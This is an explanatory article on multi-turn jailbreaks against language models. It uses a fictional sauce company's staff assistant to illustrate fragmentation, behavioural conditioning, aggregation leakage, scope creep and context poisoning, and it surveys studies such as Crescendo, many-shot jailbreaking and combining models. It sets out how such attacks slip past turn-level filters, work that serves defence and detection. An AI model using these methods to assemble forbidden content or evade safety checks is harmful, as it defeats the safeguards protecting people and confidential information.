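# Multi-turn jailbreak threat types: fragmentation, behavioural conditioning, aggregation leakage and scope creep

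## What a multi-turn jailbreak is

A multi-turn jailbreak is an attack that draws a forbidden result out of a language model over the course of a conversation. A *single-prompt jailbreak*, the older and better-studied kind, attempts this with one carefully written message. In a multi-turn jailbreak, every message may look ordinary, and sometimes every reply does too, which makes the attack hard to detect for safety systems that check one exchange at a time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports that most safety systems still work this way. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, and a *session* is one continuous conversation.

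For example, a company that makes a well-known sauce might have an AI assistant for its staff. Employees ask it about rotas, suppliers, holidays and office rules. It must not reveal the sauce recipe or identify the employee who is on medical leave, and it refuses anyone who asks directly for either.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across terabytes of largely unfiltered text, from which it also picks up harmful knowledge. *Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the second stage, called alignment, in which developers train the model further with safety examples and human feedback until it declines illegal or unethical requests. This training makes the model unlikely to give a forbidden answer, but the model still has the knowledge to produce one. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich,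 Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a jailbreak as an attempt to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by OpenAI researchers, describes how the company long trained ChatGPT's models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. This approach works against openly malicious prompts but is brittle when the intent is obscured, as it is in most multi-turn attacks. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to *safe completions*, a form of training based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user's intent is good or bad. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported less severe failures than with o3, an older model trained to refuse, though the company was comparing its own products. The change should help when a conversation ends in a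 reply that is harmful by itself. It is harder to see how it helps when each reply is safe and the harm comes only from combining them.

In February 2024, Zhou and colleagues observed that safety fine-tuning mostly used single question-and-answer pairs. Human-feedback training and red-teaming (attacking a model to test it) involved longer conversations, but these kept to one topic. In June 2026, *THRD*, a defence paper, still described safety alignment as designed mainly for single-turn interactions.

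### Why the earlier conversation comes back at every turn

The model behind a chat starts from nothing at each turn, although it seems to remember the conversation. OpenAI's documentation page *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless", and under the basic pattern in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers send the full conversation every time. So when an employee types a tenth message to the sauce firm's assistant, the software sends the model the nine earlier messages, the nine replies and the new message, and the model writes its tenth reply from all of them.

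Some services now store the conversation on their own servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still needs the earlier text as input. OpenAI bills every earlier token (the word fragments that models process) in the conversation as input, even when its server holds the history.

A model's *context window* is the text it can refer to while writing a reply. Anthropic compares it to working memory in *Context windows* and gives its capacity as up to 1 million tokens. According to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), the largest public context windows grew over the course of 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million. In a very long conversation, the model may still not receive every earlier turn in full, because the chat application may drop the oldest turns or the system may condense them. An attacker can still read the old replies on screen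 after they have left the model's window.

A model can answer follow-up questions because the earlier conversation is sent back to it with each new message, and multi-turn attacks exploit this history. In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) ran a small test on LLaMA-2 70b, an open model. They began with a friendly line from one man to another, added increasingly angry context, and measured the probability that the model would continue with a swear word. The probability rose significantly as the context became angrier. They also report that their attack is not effective on systems that keep no conversational history.

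### How every message can pass and the result still be forbidden

A *turn-level filter* is a safety check that scores one turn without the rest of the session. Suppose the sauce firm runs one on its staff assistant, and everybody knows that somebody in accounts is on medical leave, but not who. An employee asks who works in accounts and gets five names. Later he asks who is covering the accounts desk this week and gets four. He then asks whether anyone in accounts has booked a holiday, and nobody has. He can now make a very good guess at who is ill. The filter scored a staff list, a rota and a holiday calendar. None of them mentions health, and the assistant is meant to answer such questions.

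The filter checks only one answer at a time, but the leak comes from three answers combined. A stricter filter could stop it only by blocking rota questions for everyone, which would make the assistant practically useless. Mishra and colleagues call the general pattern *Conversational Risk Accumulation*, in which several acceptable turns interact to make a conversation unsafe, even though no rule clearly forbids any one of them.

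Some multi-turn attacks do show harmful content within a single turn, because a turn includes the model's reply. In Crescendo, an attack named by Russinovich and colleagues, the last reply is itself the forbidden text, so a filter that reads replies can detect it. Russinovich and Salem recorded cases in which the model complied and an output filter then intervened. A filter that reads only the user's messages doesn't have that text to check, and the final message can refer back to earlier replies without naming anything objectionable.

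Some safety systems can check several turns at once. One is Meta's Llama Guard, a *guard model*, meaning a language model that classifies messages or conversations as safe or unsafe. Even a check that reads a whole session can miss an attacker who spreads the parts of an attack over several sessions. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, their survey of multi-turn attacks, that a defender then has to link the sessions to see the harmful aim.

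### One message against a sequence

*MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that the harmful intent in a single-prompt jailbreak is usually contained in one prompt. That prompt may be long, strange or disguised, but an investigator can identify it and try it again in a new session. In a multi-turn attack, there is often no single message that reveals the attack. Each message looks like ordinary work, and the last one, sent alone, may get a refusal or make no sense. The investigator has to look at the order of the messages and the combined content of the replies.

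Li and colleagues tested whether the extra turns simply serve as extra attempts. On four models, they compared asking for harmful content once with repeating the request, slightly reworded, after each refusal. Repeating the request raised the success rate by two to six percentage points. Conversations of similar length that started from harmless, related topics succeeded far more often on all four models, so the number of attempts cannot explain most of the effect.

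A defence against one kind of attack may also do little against the other. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) looks at circuit breakers, a defence that works on a model's internal activity: earlier work had found that it held unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%, yet an automated scorer counted 54.2% of Crescendo attempts against it as successful. (The scorer did not always agree with the researchers' own definition of success, so the second figure is rough.)

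The cleanest comparison is in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024), which tested eight models with near-identical disguised requests, sent once as a single prompt and once split across several messages. Average success rates were similar, at 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for the multi-turn versions, but different requests succeeded in each format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5 the pattern was reversed, and every request that worked over several turns also worked as a single prompt.

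These per-model percentages rest on few cases. Gibbs and colleagues labelled 382 tests, and 41.7% and 8.3% are what five and one out of twelve would give. The models are also long out of date. The results still give testers reason not to assume that a model that passes in one format will pass in the other, or that multi-turn attacks are always stronger than single-turn ones.

### The four types

Mishra and colleagues sort these conversations by how the risk builds up. Four of their types cover most of what someone defending the sauce firm's assistant would have to recognise.

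- *Fragmentation* splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. An employee puts separate questions to the assistant about purchasing, mixing and cooking, and assembles the recipe from the answers.
- *Behavioural conditioning* makes a model refuse less through the earlier course of the conversation. The assistant declines to discuss the recipe at first and then, after a long stretch of reframed requests and small concessions, gives an answer that it would have refused in a new session.
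- *Aggregation leakage* happens when facts that are harmless one by one together reveal something protected. The staff list, the rota and the holiday calendar did this to the employee on medical leave.
- *Scope creep*, which Mishra and colleagues call intent drift, is the movement of a session's goal from its stated, permitted purpose to a forbidden one. A session that opens as help with an allergen label ends up at the exact quantities in the sauce, and no step along the way is much of a jump.

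The paper lists a fifth type, context poisoning, in which a user plants misleading text, such as a made-up policy, in the conversation and relies on it in later turns. The types can overlap, and the paper presents the list as a starting point.

### A short history

Research on jailbreaks began with single prompts, which people collected on forums and websites. Zhou and colleagues credit *Multi-Step Jailbreak*, a 2023 paper by another Li and co-authors, as a forerunner that used multi-turn dialogue. Their own paper, from February 2024, was among the first to treat the conversation as the weak point. They turned 520 harmful requests into short conversations and tested them on the commercial models of the time.

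The study's three checkers gave very different results. GPT-4, acting as judge, marked about 39% of the conversations with GPT-4 as harmful, while Llama Guard flagged fewer than 9% of them and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none. Using GPT-4 to judge its own responses is not ideal, but the researchers read some of the cases and agreed with its judgments.

The Crescendo paper followed on 2 April 2024. In it, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a conversation could start with a general question, build on the model's replies and end with content that the model refuses to produce when asked for it directly. They also built a tool that automates the process, and told OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic about the attack three months before publishing. USENIX Security 2025, a major computer security conference, later accepted the paper.

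Much of the work since then has gone into automation. *THRD* lists several methods, including ActorAttack (Ren and colleagues, 2024), which looks for many routes to the same goal; Tempest (Zhou and Arel, 2025), which explores many conversations in parallel; and X-Teaming (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which divides planning and checking among several cooperating models. Li and colleagues had counted 45 distinct methods by 10 August 2026.

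The terms for these attacks are newer than the attacks themselves. Li and colleagues criticise existing work for treating the attacks as a loose collection of prompt patterns, and propose classifying them by how the attacker organises the harmful intent. Mishra and colleagues proposed Conversational Risk Accumulation and its types only in July 2026, so older papers use other labels for the same conversations.

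### The border case: one prompt with an invented conversation

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, from April 2024, describes an attack on the border between single-turn and multi-turn. The attacker sends a single prompt containing a fake dialogue, in which an AI assistant readily answers one harmful question after another, followed by the real request. The prompt resembles a long conversation in which the model has already complied many times, though the model wrote none of it.

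Li and colleagues exclude prompts containing an invented dialogue from their survey. Their definition requires either at least two attacker queries with the target model's responses or several coordinated conversations, and a prompt of this kind involves only one query and one response. The exclusion also makes practical sense because the whole attack arrives in one message, so a turn-level filter can examine all of it, and the attacker gets no replies to adapt to.

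The distinction is harder to make for a company that offers a model through an API, because whoever sends the conversation history can also write it. Anthropic's documentation says developers can include earlier assistant turns that did not come from Claude, which has legitimate uses. An invented conversation can therefore have the same format as a real one, and a monitor that reads only the incoming request has no sure way to tell them apart. A chat application that keeps the history on its own servers can prevent its users from inventing earlier turns. Before a suspicious transcript is counted as a multi-turn jailbreak, the server's logs are worth checking to see whether the model actually wrote the replies in it.

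## Deciding which of the four types a conversation shows

After server logs confirm that a suspicious conversation happened, an investigator has to work out whether it was an attack and, if so, which type. The type determines where to look for the damage. Fragmentation scatters the forbidden material across many replies, while behavioural conditioning usually ends in one reply that contains all of it.

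### The formal definition

Mishra and colleagues define Conversational Risk Accumulation, the wider class that the types belong to, with a few symbols. A session S is a sequence of turns, t₁ to tₙ. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole breaks a policy and 0 if it doesn't. A turn-level filter, g, gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1 from that turn alone. A second function, G, scores a turn together with everything that came before it. A session belongs to the class if it meets three conditions:

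1. y(S) = 1, so the session breaks a policy.
2. g(t) < τ for every turn, so no turn reaches the filter's threshold τ.
3. For some function G, the score reaches a session threshold θ on at least one turn.

One example is the employee who used a staff list, a rota and a holiday calendar to work out which colleague in accounts is ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm's filter blocks at 0.5 and scores his three turns 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. A monitor that also reads the earlier answers and raises an alarm at 0.7 might score them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The session then meets all three conditions, the last on the third turn.

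The first condition depends on how the firm wrote its policy. If the rule bans only answers that mention somebody's health, this session broke no rule and y(S) is 0. The firm needs a rule about outcomes, such as one that nobody should be able to learn from the assistant who is on medical leave.

The second condition depends on the filter, and the class shrinks as the filter improves. A Crescendo attack, which ends in a forbidden reply, counts as risk accumulation if the filter reads only the user's messages, but not if it also reads replies and scores the last one high. A perfect turn-level filter would flag every turn that breaks the policy by itself. That would remove most behavioural conditioning from the class and leave the conversations that are harmful only when their turns are combined. So a claim about how common these sessions are means little unless the reader knows which filter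 was used.

The third condition excludes almost nothing. It requires only that some function G exists, and a function that gives every turn of every conversation a score of 1 would meet it, though it would be useless as a monitor because it would flag every harmless conversation too. The condition becomes restrictive only if G has to be a usable monitor, say one that flags no more than 1% of harmless conversations. Even then, an attack that no such monitor can detect would fall outside the class, however much harm it did. This is a fault in the definition and not in the experiments, where Mishra and colleagues build particular monitors and measure their false alarms.

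For someone reading logs, the useful conditions are the first two, that the session reached a forbidden result and that every turn passed the filter running at the time. An attempt that the assistant resisted to the end fails the first condition, though a defender would still want to know about it.

### Five types on paper, other types in the data

Mishra and colleagues divide the class into five types.

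| Type | How the risk builds up | Why a turn-level filter misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | The user splits forbidden know-how into harmless-looking questions | Nothing puts the answers together |
| Behavioural conditioning | Reframing, pressure and small escalations weaken the model's refusals | The filter has no record of how the model refused earlier |
| Aggregation leakage | Harmless facts add up to a sensitive inference | Each fact is safe to disclose by itself |
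| Intent drift (scope creep) | The session's goal moves through small changes of topic | Nothing tracks the goal |
| Context poisoning | Misleading text in the history biases later replies | The system trusts earlier turns |

The paper uses a different list for its benchmark, CRA-Bench, a set of scripted conversations for testing detectors. The benchmark's description lists templates for fragmentation, behavioural conditioning, "multi-vector" and "scope creep", but doesn't define the last two. Presumably scope creep is another name for intent drift, and multi-vector means an attack that combines types.

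The released conversations follow yet another list of types. The first 1,200 cover fragmentation, behavioural conditioning and aggregation leakage, and half of them are benign twins, harmless conversations that match the attacks in length and topic. An expansion to 2,000 adds two families missing from the table of types. In *persona priming*, the user gets the model to play an unrestricted character and then makes the harmful request within that role. In *context stuffing*, the user puts a harmful request between long stretches of harmless talk. Mishra and colleagues leave intent drift and context poisoning for later versions.

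Persona priming fits easily under behavioural conditioning. Context stuffing is harder to place because the harmful request sits in a single turn, where a turn-level filter could catch it, so the session meets the second condition only if the filter is poor. Scope creep is a larger problem for anyone defending the sauce firm's assistant, because the table lists it but the release includes no family of test conversations for it.

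### Context poisoning and its neighbour

Context poisoning is close to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and the model follows the text as an instruction. The text is often in a web page or document that the user didn't write. Mishra and colleagues cite research on prompt injection as a reason for including context poisoning. They distinguish the two by duration, since poisoned text stays in the conversation and can bias many later replies.

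An employee who pastes in a fake head-office notice about who may see the sauce recipe, then refers to it several turns later, is using context poisoning. If a supplier had hidden the same notice in a PDF that the assistant opened, a security team would call it prompt injection, although the model receives much the same words in both cases. Who planted the text matters in practice because the firm has a problem with an employee in the first case, and with a document that may have reached other employees in the second.

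Context poisoning can also look like behavioural conditioning, since the planted notice makes the model refuse less. To tell them apart, an investigator can delete the notice from a copy of the conversation and rerun the last request. If the model now refuses, the notice was responsible.

### A procedure for labelling

Fragmentation and aggregation leakage describe harm that lies in several answers taken together. Behavioural conditioning and scope creep describe a change during the conversation, in the model's willingness and the session's goal respectively. A conversation can therefore have a label of each kind. The steps below check for the harm first and then for the change.

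1. Write down the forbidden result and the rule that the session broke. If it broke none, there is nothing to label, except perhaps a failed attempt.
2. Read each reply by itself. If one reply contains the forbidden result, skip the next step.
3. Read the replies together. If they add up to the forbidden text or instructions, the label is fragmentation. If they let a reader infer something about a person or an asset that no reply states, the label is aggregation leakage.
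4. Ask the last request alone in a new session. If the model refuses there but answered in the original conversation, the history changed the answer, and the label is behavioural conditioning.
5. Compare the purpose at the start with the purpose at the end. If it moved from a permitted one to a forbidden one, add scope creep.

In the third step, fragmentation and aggregation leakage can be hard to tell apart, because a sauce recipe is both an asset and a set of instructions. If somebody could paste the replies end to end and have the recipe, the attack is fragmentation. If they would have to deduce a fact that appears in none of the replies, it is aggregation leakage.

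The fourth step is the *fresh-session check*, which must use the same model version, settings and standing instructions from the developer. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so one refusal proves little and the tester should repeat the request several times.

The last message may not make sense on its own. If the employee's final question was "and how much of the second one?", the tester has to spell out what it refers to, and the model may refuse the new wording because it is more explicit. To rule that out, the tester can also ask the reworded question at the end of the original conversation. If the model answers it there but refuses it in a new session, the difference comes from the history.

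The procedure starts by identifying the broken rule because a changed answer does not prove an attack. An assistant might decline a question about ingredients asked without context, then properly answer it after an employee explains that a customer has a nut allergy.

The check often finds a difference. Li and colleagues found that direct requests succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-4o, while conversations that began on harmless topics succeeded 71% of the time. On Llama-3, which is also an old model, the rates were 34% and 96%. The conversation isn't always the cause, though, because about a third of the goals on Llama-3 needed no history.

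If the model also gives the forbidden answer in a new session, and the user's purpose never changed, the extra turns did not cause the failure. The cause is then either a gap in the model's refusals or a single-prompt jailbreak in the last message. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025) includes some cases of this kind, from a study in which 48 master's students in Rome attacked a small Italian language model. In 110 of the 1,364 conversations, the students asked directly, without any technique, and seven of those attempts succeeded.

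### Four conversations with the staff assistant

Four employees of the sauce firm have each had a conversation with the assistant that worries the security team.

An employee in marketing spends an afternoon asking about stock, pans and cooking times. None of the replies is a recipe, but together they contain most of one. Her last request gets the same answer in a new session, so the earlier turns didn't affect it, which rules out behavioural conditioning. She also never stated a purpose that her questions could move away from, which rules out scope creep, so the conversation is classified as fragmentation.

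A driver asks for the recipe outright and the assistant refuses. He reframes the request several times, collects small concessions, and finally receives the whole recipe in one reply. When the security team asks the assistant his last question in five new sessions, it refuses each time. The label is therefore behavioural conditioning. It isn't scope creep, because he wanted the recipe from the first message.

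The third conversation is harder to judge. A salesperson starts with a customer's complaint about a best-before date. The conversation moves to how sauces spoil, then to how laboratories test them. By the end, he is asking what kind of test would show the proportions of the ingredients in a finished bottle, because he would like to sell a sauce just like it. Everything the assistant told him is general food science, which it would tell anyone in a new session. The harm is that the assistant is now helping him copy the sauce, so the label is scope creep. This label applies only if the firm's policy forbids such help. If the policy forbids only disclosing the recipe, he broke no rule and the procedure ends at the first step.

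The fourth conversation shows both scope creep and aggregation leakage. A manager asks for help planning cover in accounts, which is a normal part of her job, and the assistant tells her that payroll needs cover until the end of March. She then drops the plan and asks who normally runs payroll, when that person was last in the office and whether anyone is forwarding their post. No reply mentions medical leave, and the assistant would give any one of the answers to any manager, but together they identify the employee. The scope creep led to the aggregation leakage, and it is worth labelling as well because somebody could have intervened when the questions stopped being about cover.

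### Attacks that one turn, or one session, does not show

The type of threat is separate from how much of the record an investigator must read. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the *turn level*, a monitor has only the current message and reply. At the *session level*, it has one whole conversation, and at the *cross-session level*, it can examine several linked conversations together.

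Li and colleagues surveyed 45 published attack methods and recorded the least context that exposes the harmful intent of each. They placed six methods at the turn level, 28 at the session level and 11 at the cross-session level. Even a monitor with a full view of each conversation would therefore lack some of the evidence for about a quarter of the methods. The counts don't measure how often people use each kind of method against real assistants.

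Most of those 11 methods are *branching* attacks, in which the attacker runs several versions of a conversation towards the same goal and uses what happens in one to steer the others. The version that succeeds may still contain the forbidden answer, in which case a session-level monitor could catch it. Linking the versions also shows the other attempts the attacker used to get there. The other three methods split the task across separate sessions and combine the results elsewhere, so no single session needs to contain enough to reveal the attack.

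The marketing employee could easily split her questions across three sessions, asking about stock on Monday, pans on Wednesday and cooking times on Friday. Mishra and colleagues' definition doesn't cover this, because it applies to one session at a time and none of the three breaks a policy by itself. The security team would find the attack only by linking the sessions, for instance through her staff account.

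Fragmentation and aggregation leakage can both be spread across several sessions, because the attacker combines the answers outside the model. Behavioural conditioning normally needs a single session, because it relies on the earlier conversation, which a new session lacks unless the assistant keeps a memory between sessions. Scope creep happens within one session by definition, though a user could open a new conversation and continue from where the old one ended.

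### How other researchers sort the same attacks

Li's group and the Rome group have proposed different ways to classify jailbreaks, and neither set of categories matches the four types.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | What it sorts by | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Conversations | How the risk builds up | Five types |
| Li and colleagues | Attack methods | Where the attacker organises the harmful intent | Four overlapping dimensions |
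| Sorokoletova and colleagues | Conversations | The trick that gets past the model's safeguards | 50 strategies in seven families |

The four dimensions in Li and colleagues' August 2026 survey describe what the attacker does. In *dialogue escalation*, earlier messages shape how the model interprets a later request. In *strategy refinement*, the attacker plans a route to the goal and may revise it after each reply. Only *trajectory branching* and *session splitting* need several conversations.

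Of the 45 methods, 33 have more than one of these labels. Dialogue escalation applies to 40 of the 45, so that label alone does little to distinguish them. It covers both gradual escalation and splitting a task within one conversation, which Mishra and colleagues separate into behavioural conditioning and fragmentation. Li and colleagues use a different label if the attacker splits the task over several sessions, although the same sauce firm recipe would leak either way.

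Their scheme suits a researcher who has a description of the attack method. It is harder to apply to a transcript from a company's logs, because the transcript doesn't show whether a person followed a fixed script, improvised, or had another model plan each message.

Sorokoletova and colleagues sort attacks by the persuasive or linguistic technique in the messages, using seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They put splitting a task into fragments under cognitive overload, along with requests disguised as mathematics. They put gradual escalation under data poisoning, along with many-shot jailbreaking, which places an invented conversation in a single prompt. Aggregation leakage has no obvious place in the scheme, because a question about a rota, for example, uses no such technique.

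A more common approach sorts conversations by the harm in the output, such as violence or a breach of privacy. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues argue in *Guarding the Guardrails*, the 2026 conference version of the same work, that harm labels do little to help detect multi-turn attacks. The harm often becomes explicit only late in the conversation, and the labels don't describe the messages that steered the model towards it. This is a good reason to record the type as well as the harm. If the log recorded only "confidential information", the marketing employee's conversation would look the same as the driver's, although the employee exposed a gap in how the firm checks combinations of answers and the driver got the assistant to abandon a refusal.

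### Whether two people would choose the same label

A classification is useful for counting attacks only if different people apply it in the same way. Mishra and colleagues have not tested this for their five types. They acknowledge that they would need a labelled collection of conversations and a study of agreement between annotators to show that people can apply the types reliably and that the types are mutually exclusive. Their benchmark can't provide this evidence because a script generated each conversation from a template for a known type, so nobody had to read the conversations to label them.

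Li and colleagues compared the judgments of two reviewers, who agreed on 40 of the 45 methods (89%) and settled the other five by discussion. This is limited evidence of how well people would agree on transcripts, because the reviewers were classifying published methods and had each paper's description of the workflow to help them. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach because one label applied to nearly every method. Most of the disputes were about whether the attacker changed strategy during the attack or only while preparing it, and whether a defender would need to link several branches to see a coordinated search. An investigator with only one transcript often couldn't settle either question.

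Sorokoletova and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques used in 91 dialogues where a jailbreak had succeeded, with the final reply removed. On average, it found 22% of the technique families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. Either vague categories or a weak classifier could explain these low figures. The taxonomy helped more when GPT-5 only had to decide whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, raising its detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. However, all 91 dialogues were attacks, so the test couldn't show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 more likely to accuse innocent users.

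Annotators would probably disagree most about the border between behavioural conditioning and scope creep. In a Crescendo attack, for example, the model may give the forbidden reply without having refused anything earlier. Mishra and colleagues' example of conditioning begins with refusals that weaken, so an annotator who follows it closely might choose intent drift. An annotator who runs the fresh-session check would choose behavioural conditioning, and would add scope creep if the user had opened with a stated, permitted purpose.

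Before a firm trusts counts of the four types in its own logs, it should have two people label the same sample separately. They should record the result of the fresh-session check next to each label, so that if they disagree about the type, they will still know whether the history changed the answer.

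## Fragmentation: a forbidden task split into harmless-looking parts

A fragmentation attack ends with someone combining a set of harmless answers into the forbidden result. Most of what a defender can do depends on where this happens. If the attacker asks the model to combine the answers, the forbidden text appears in a reply, but if the attacker combines them outside the conversation, in a notebook or with another program, it never passes through the model.

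### The sauce recipe in four answers

Suppose the marketing employee who tried to get the sauce recipe asks the staff assistant four questions. Each is a question that someone at the firm has a good reason to ask.

| What she asks about | Who normally needs to know | What she gains |
|---|---|---|
| What the storeroom puts out for one batch of the tomato base | The stock controller | The main ingredients and their weights |
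| What the spice mix contains | Staff who answer allergy questions | The other ingredients |
| The order for filling the kettle | A new cook | The method |
| How hot the kettle runs, and for how long | The maintenance engineer | The cooking temperature and time |

She now has the whole recipe except the proportions inside the spice mix. If she asks the assistant to put the four answers on one page, the model may detect the recipe and refuse, or a filter that checks replies can block the page. Neither safeguard works if she copies the answers into a document herself, because she never made a forbidden request and no reply contained the recipe. The assistant followed its rules all four times, so training it to refuse more reliably would not have helped.

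Testers can miss this kind of attack too. Li and colleagues' general model of a multi-turn attack includes a separate step that selects material for the judge, the person or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. For simple attacks this is just the latest reply, but for others the step has to gather text from several conversations. A judge who read only the assistant's last reply to the marketing employee would see a kettle temperature and record a failed attack.

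### An adversary who works out the answer

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of this attack that distinguishes two kinds of attacker by their goals. A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a forbidden output, and succeeds only if it does. An *inferential adversary* wants to know something, and benefits from any reply that makes the right answer easier to guess. The marketing employee is an inferential adversary as long as she puts the parts together herself.

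On this view, an attack like Crescendo belongs with ordinary jailbreaks because it has to end in a forbidden reply. *Payload splitting* also belongs there, despite sounding like fragmentation, because the model still has to produce the forbidden answer. The attacker splits up the wording of a forbidden request so that a filter won't recognise it, then has the model put the words back together.

To measure what an inferential adversary gains, Glukhov and colleagues compare the adversary's belief in the right answer before and after questioning the model:

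leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

Here p(before) is the probability the adversary assigned to the right answer at the start, and p(after) is the probability at the end. Suppose a rival of the sauce firm has narrowed the recipe down to four equally likely versions. After a series of harmless questions, the rival is 90% sure of the right one. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15. If the rival had become certain, it would have been 1.39.

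The formula multiplies the logarithm by p(after) to distinguish cases where confidence grows by the same factor but ends at very different levels. An adversary who goes from 10% to 90% and one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% both become nine times more confident, but the second still has almost no idea. With the multiplier, their leakages are about 1.98 and 0.02.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model acted as the adversary, questioning a larger one, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 screened both the questions and the replies. The researchers kept only questions that Llama Guard flagged when the adversary asked them directly. They compared PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting its prompt until the model answers, with splitting the question into parts.

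Splitting leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons. With Mistral 7B as the adversary, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for PAIR. On chemistry, with the same adversary, the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a gap small enough to be chance. Splitting also set off the filter less often. A typical attack took six exchanges, and the filter flagged an average of 0.03 to 0.34 exchanges per attack, depending on the adversary and subject. For PAIR, the range was 0.13 to 2.07.

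The comparison puts PAIR at a disadvantage, because PAIR had to get a straight answer to a question that the filter was already known to block. Real attackers face the same situation, though, so the result fairly illustrates why somebody would split a question. The measure is less practical, because it needs a known right answer and an adversary whose probabilities a researcher can read. It doesn't suit cases like the marketing employee's, which are not multiple-choice tests.

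### Why limiting leakage costs usefulness

A provider could try to limit leakage regardless of what the individual replies look like. Glukhov and colleagues call this *information censorship*. The provider picks a number of questions, k, and a limit, ε, and guarantees that no set of k questions from any adversary it has allowed for leaks more than ε on average.

Nobody can check every possible set of k questions, so the researchers prove a limit on the total leakage. If no single answer leaks more than ε, then k answers together leak at most k × ε, plus an extra term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero in some cases, but not always in fragmentation. For example, one reply might give the combined weight of the salt and sugar in a batch, and another the weight of the sugar. Either reply alone reveals very little about the weight of the salt, but together they give it exactly.

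Glukhov and colleagues then describe a mechanism that keeps a single answer within the leakage limit. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. The provider finds t by dividing the permitted leakage by the leakage of the most revealing answer the model could give.

Suppose the sauce firm will accept a total leakage of 0.2 over twenty questions, and the extra term is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.01. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.1, t is one tenth, and the assistant returns a blank nine times out of ten. An honest employee who asks the same questions gets blanks just as often, so the assistant keeps only a tenth of its usefulness wherever the mechanism applies.

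A better mechanism might waste less, but the paper also proves a limit for every mechanism of this kind. An honest user can learn at most ε from an answer, plus one term for how much the user's question differs from the forbidden one and another for how much the answer steers an adversary towards a harmless conclusion. A driver who asks about holidays need not lose anything, but the new cook is worse off because he needs nearly all the information that the marketing employee wants to steal.

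The proof assumes an idealised provider that knows every forbidden question, what each adversary believes at the start, and which of all possible questions is the most revealing. No real provider knows these things. The useful lesson is that a limit on leakage most hinders honest people whose work is close to the forbidden information.

The guarantee also holds for only k questions. To enforce it, the provider has to count one person's questions across all their sessions, which is a separate problem.

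### One model in three roles

Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, tested a form of fragmentation in which the model itself combines the parts. They gave a single model three roles: one to divide a harmful request into questions, one to answer them, and one to combine the answers. They tried 520 harmful requests on five small open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Direct requests succeeded 4.2% to 26.4% of the time. With the three roles, the success rate was 77.5% to 95.4%, and it varied by only a few percentage points over five runs.

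These rates partly reflect lenient scoring. Srivastav and Zhang used another language model as the judge and told it to count an attack as successful if the reply addressed the request in any way, even as fiction or with warnings. Only an explicit refusal or a completely unrelated answer counted as a failure, so a vague or useless reply could count as a success.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from splitting the request. The combining role could see the original request as well as the answers, and Srivastav and Zhang point out that it reworked harmless material into something harmful rather than just joining the answers together. So at the last step, the model wrote new forbidden text for a request that it would usually have refused. The role and the pages of surrounding text may have made it more likely to comply, as they would in behavioural conditioning. A useful control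 would have given the combining role the same request with unrelated answers, but the study doesn't include one.

For a defender, this is the easier version of fragmentation, because the harm ends up in a single reply.

### A strong model and a weak one

An attacker who wants help joining the parts can also use a different model for that. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with two models: a *frontier model*, among the most capable available, which refuses harmful requests, and a weaker open model that rarely refuses but can't do the whole task. The attacker gives the hard but harmless parts to the frontier model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one.

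The largest experiment had 300 cases, each with the goal of producing working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the frontier model, never succeeded alone, mostly because it refused. Llama 2 70B, the weak model, succeeded alone in 2.0% of cases. Together, the two models succeeded in 42.7%.

As a control, Jones and colleagues had Llama 2 70B do both halves of the divided task itself. It succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so dividing the task achieved little until a stronger model took over the hard part.

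The size of the gain depended on the task. On 130 tasks that called for hacking scripts, the success rate of another open model, Mixtral, rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Claude 3 Opus. For explicit images of people doing yoga on a beach, a strong and a weak image model together succeeded 54% of the time, while neither exceeded 12% alone. Combining models also helped with political tweets meant to manipulate particular readers, although GPT-4 simulated the readers. The models are all old now, and GPT-4 also judged the code and the scripts. Jones and colleagues accept that security experts would have been better judges, but there were 12,000 pieces of code to label.

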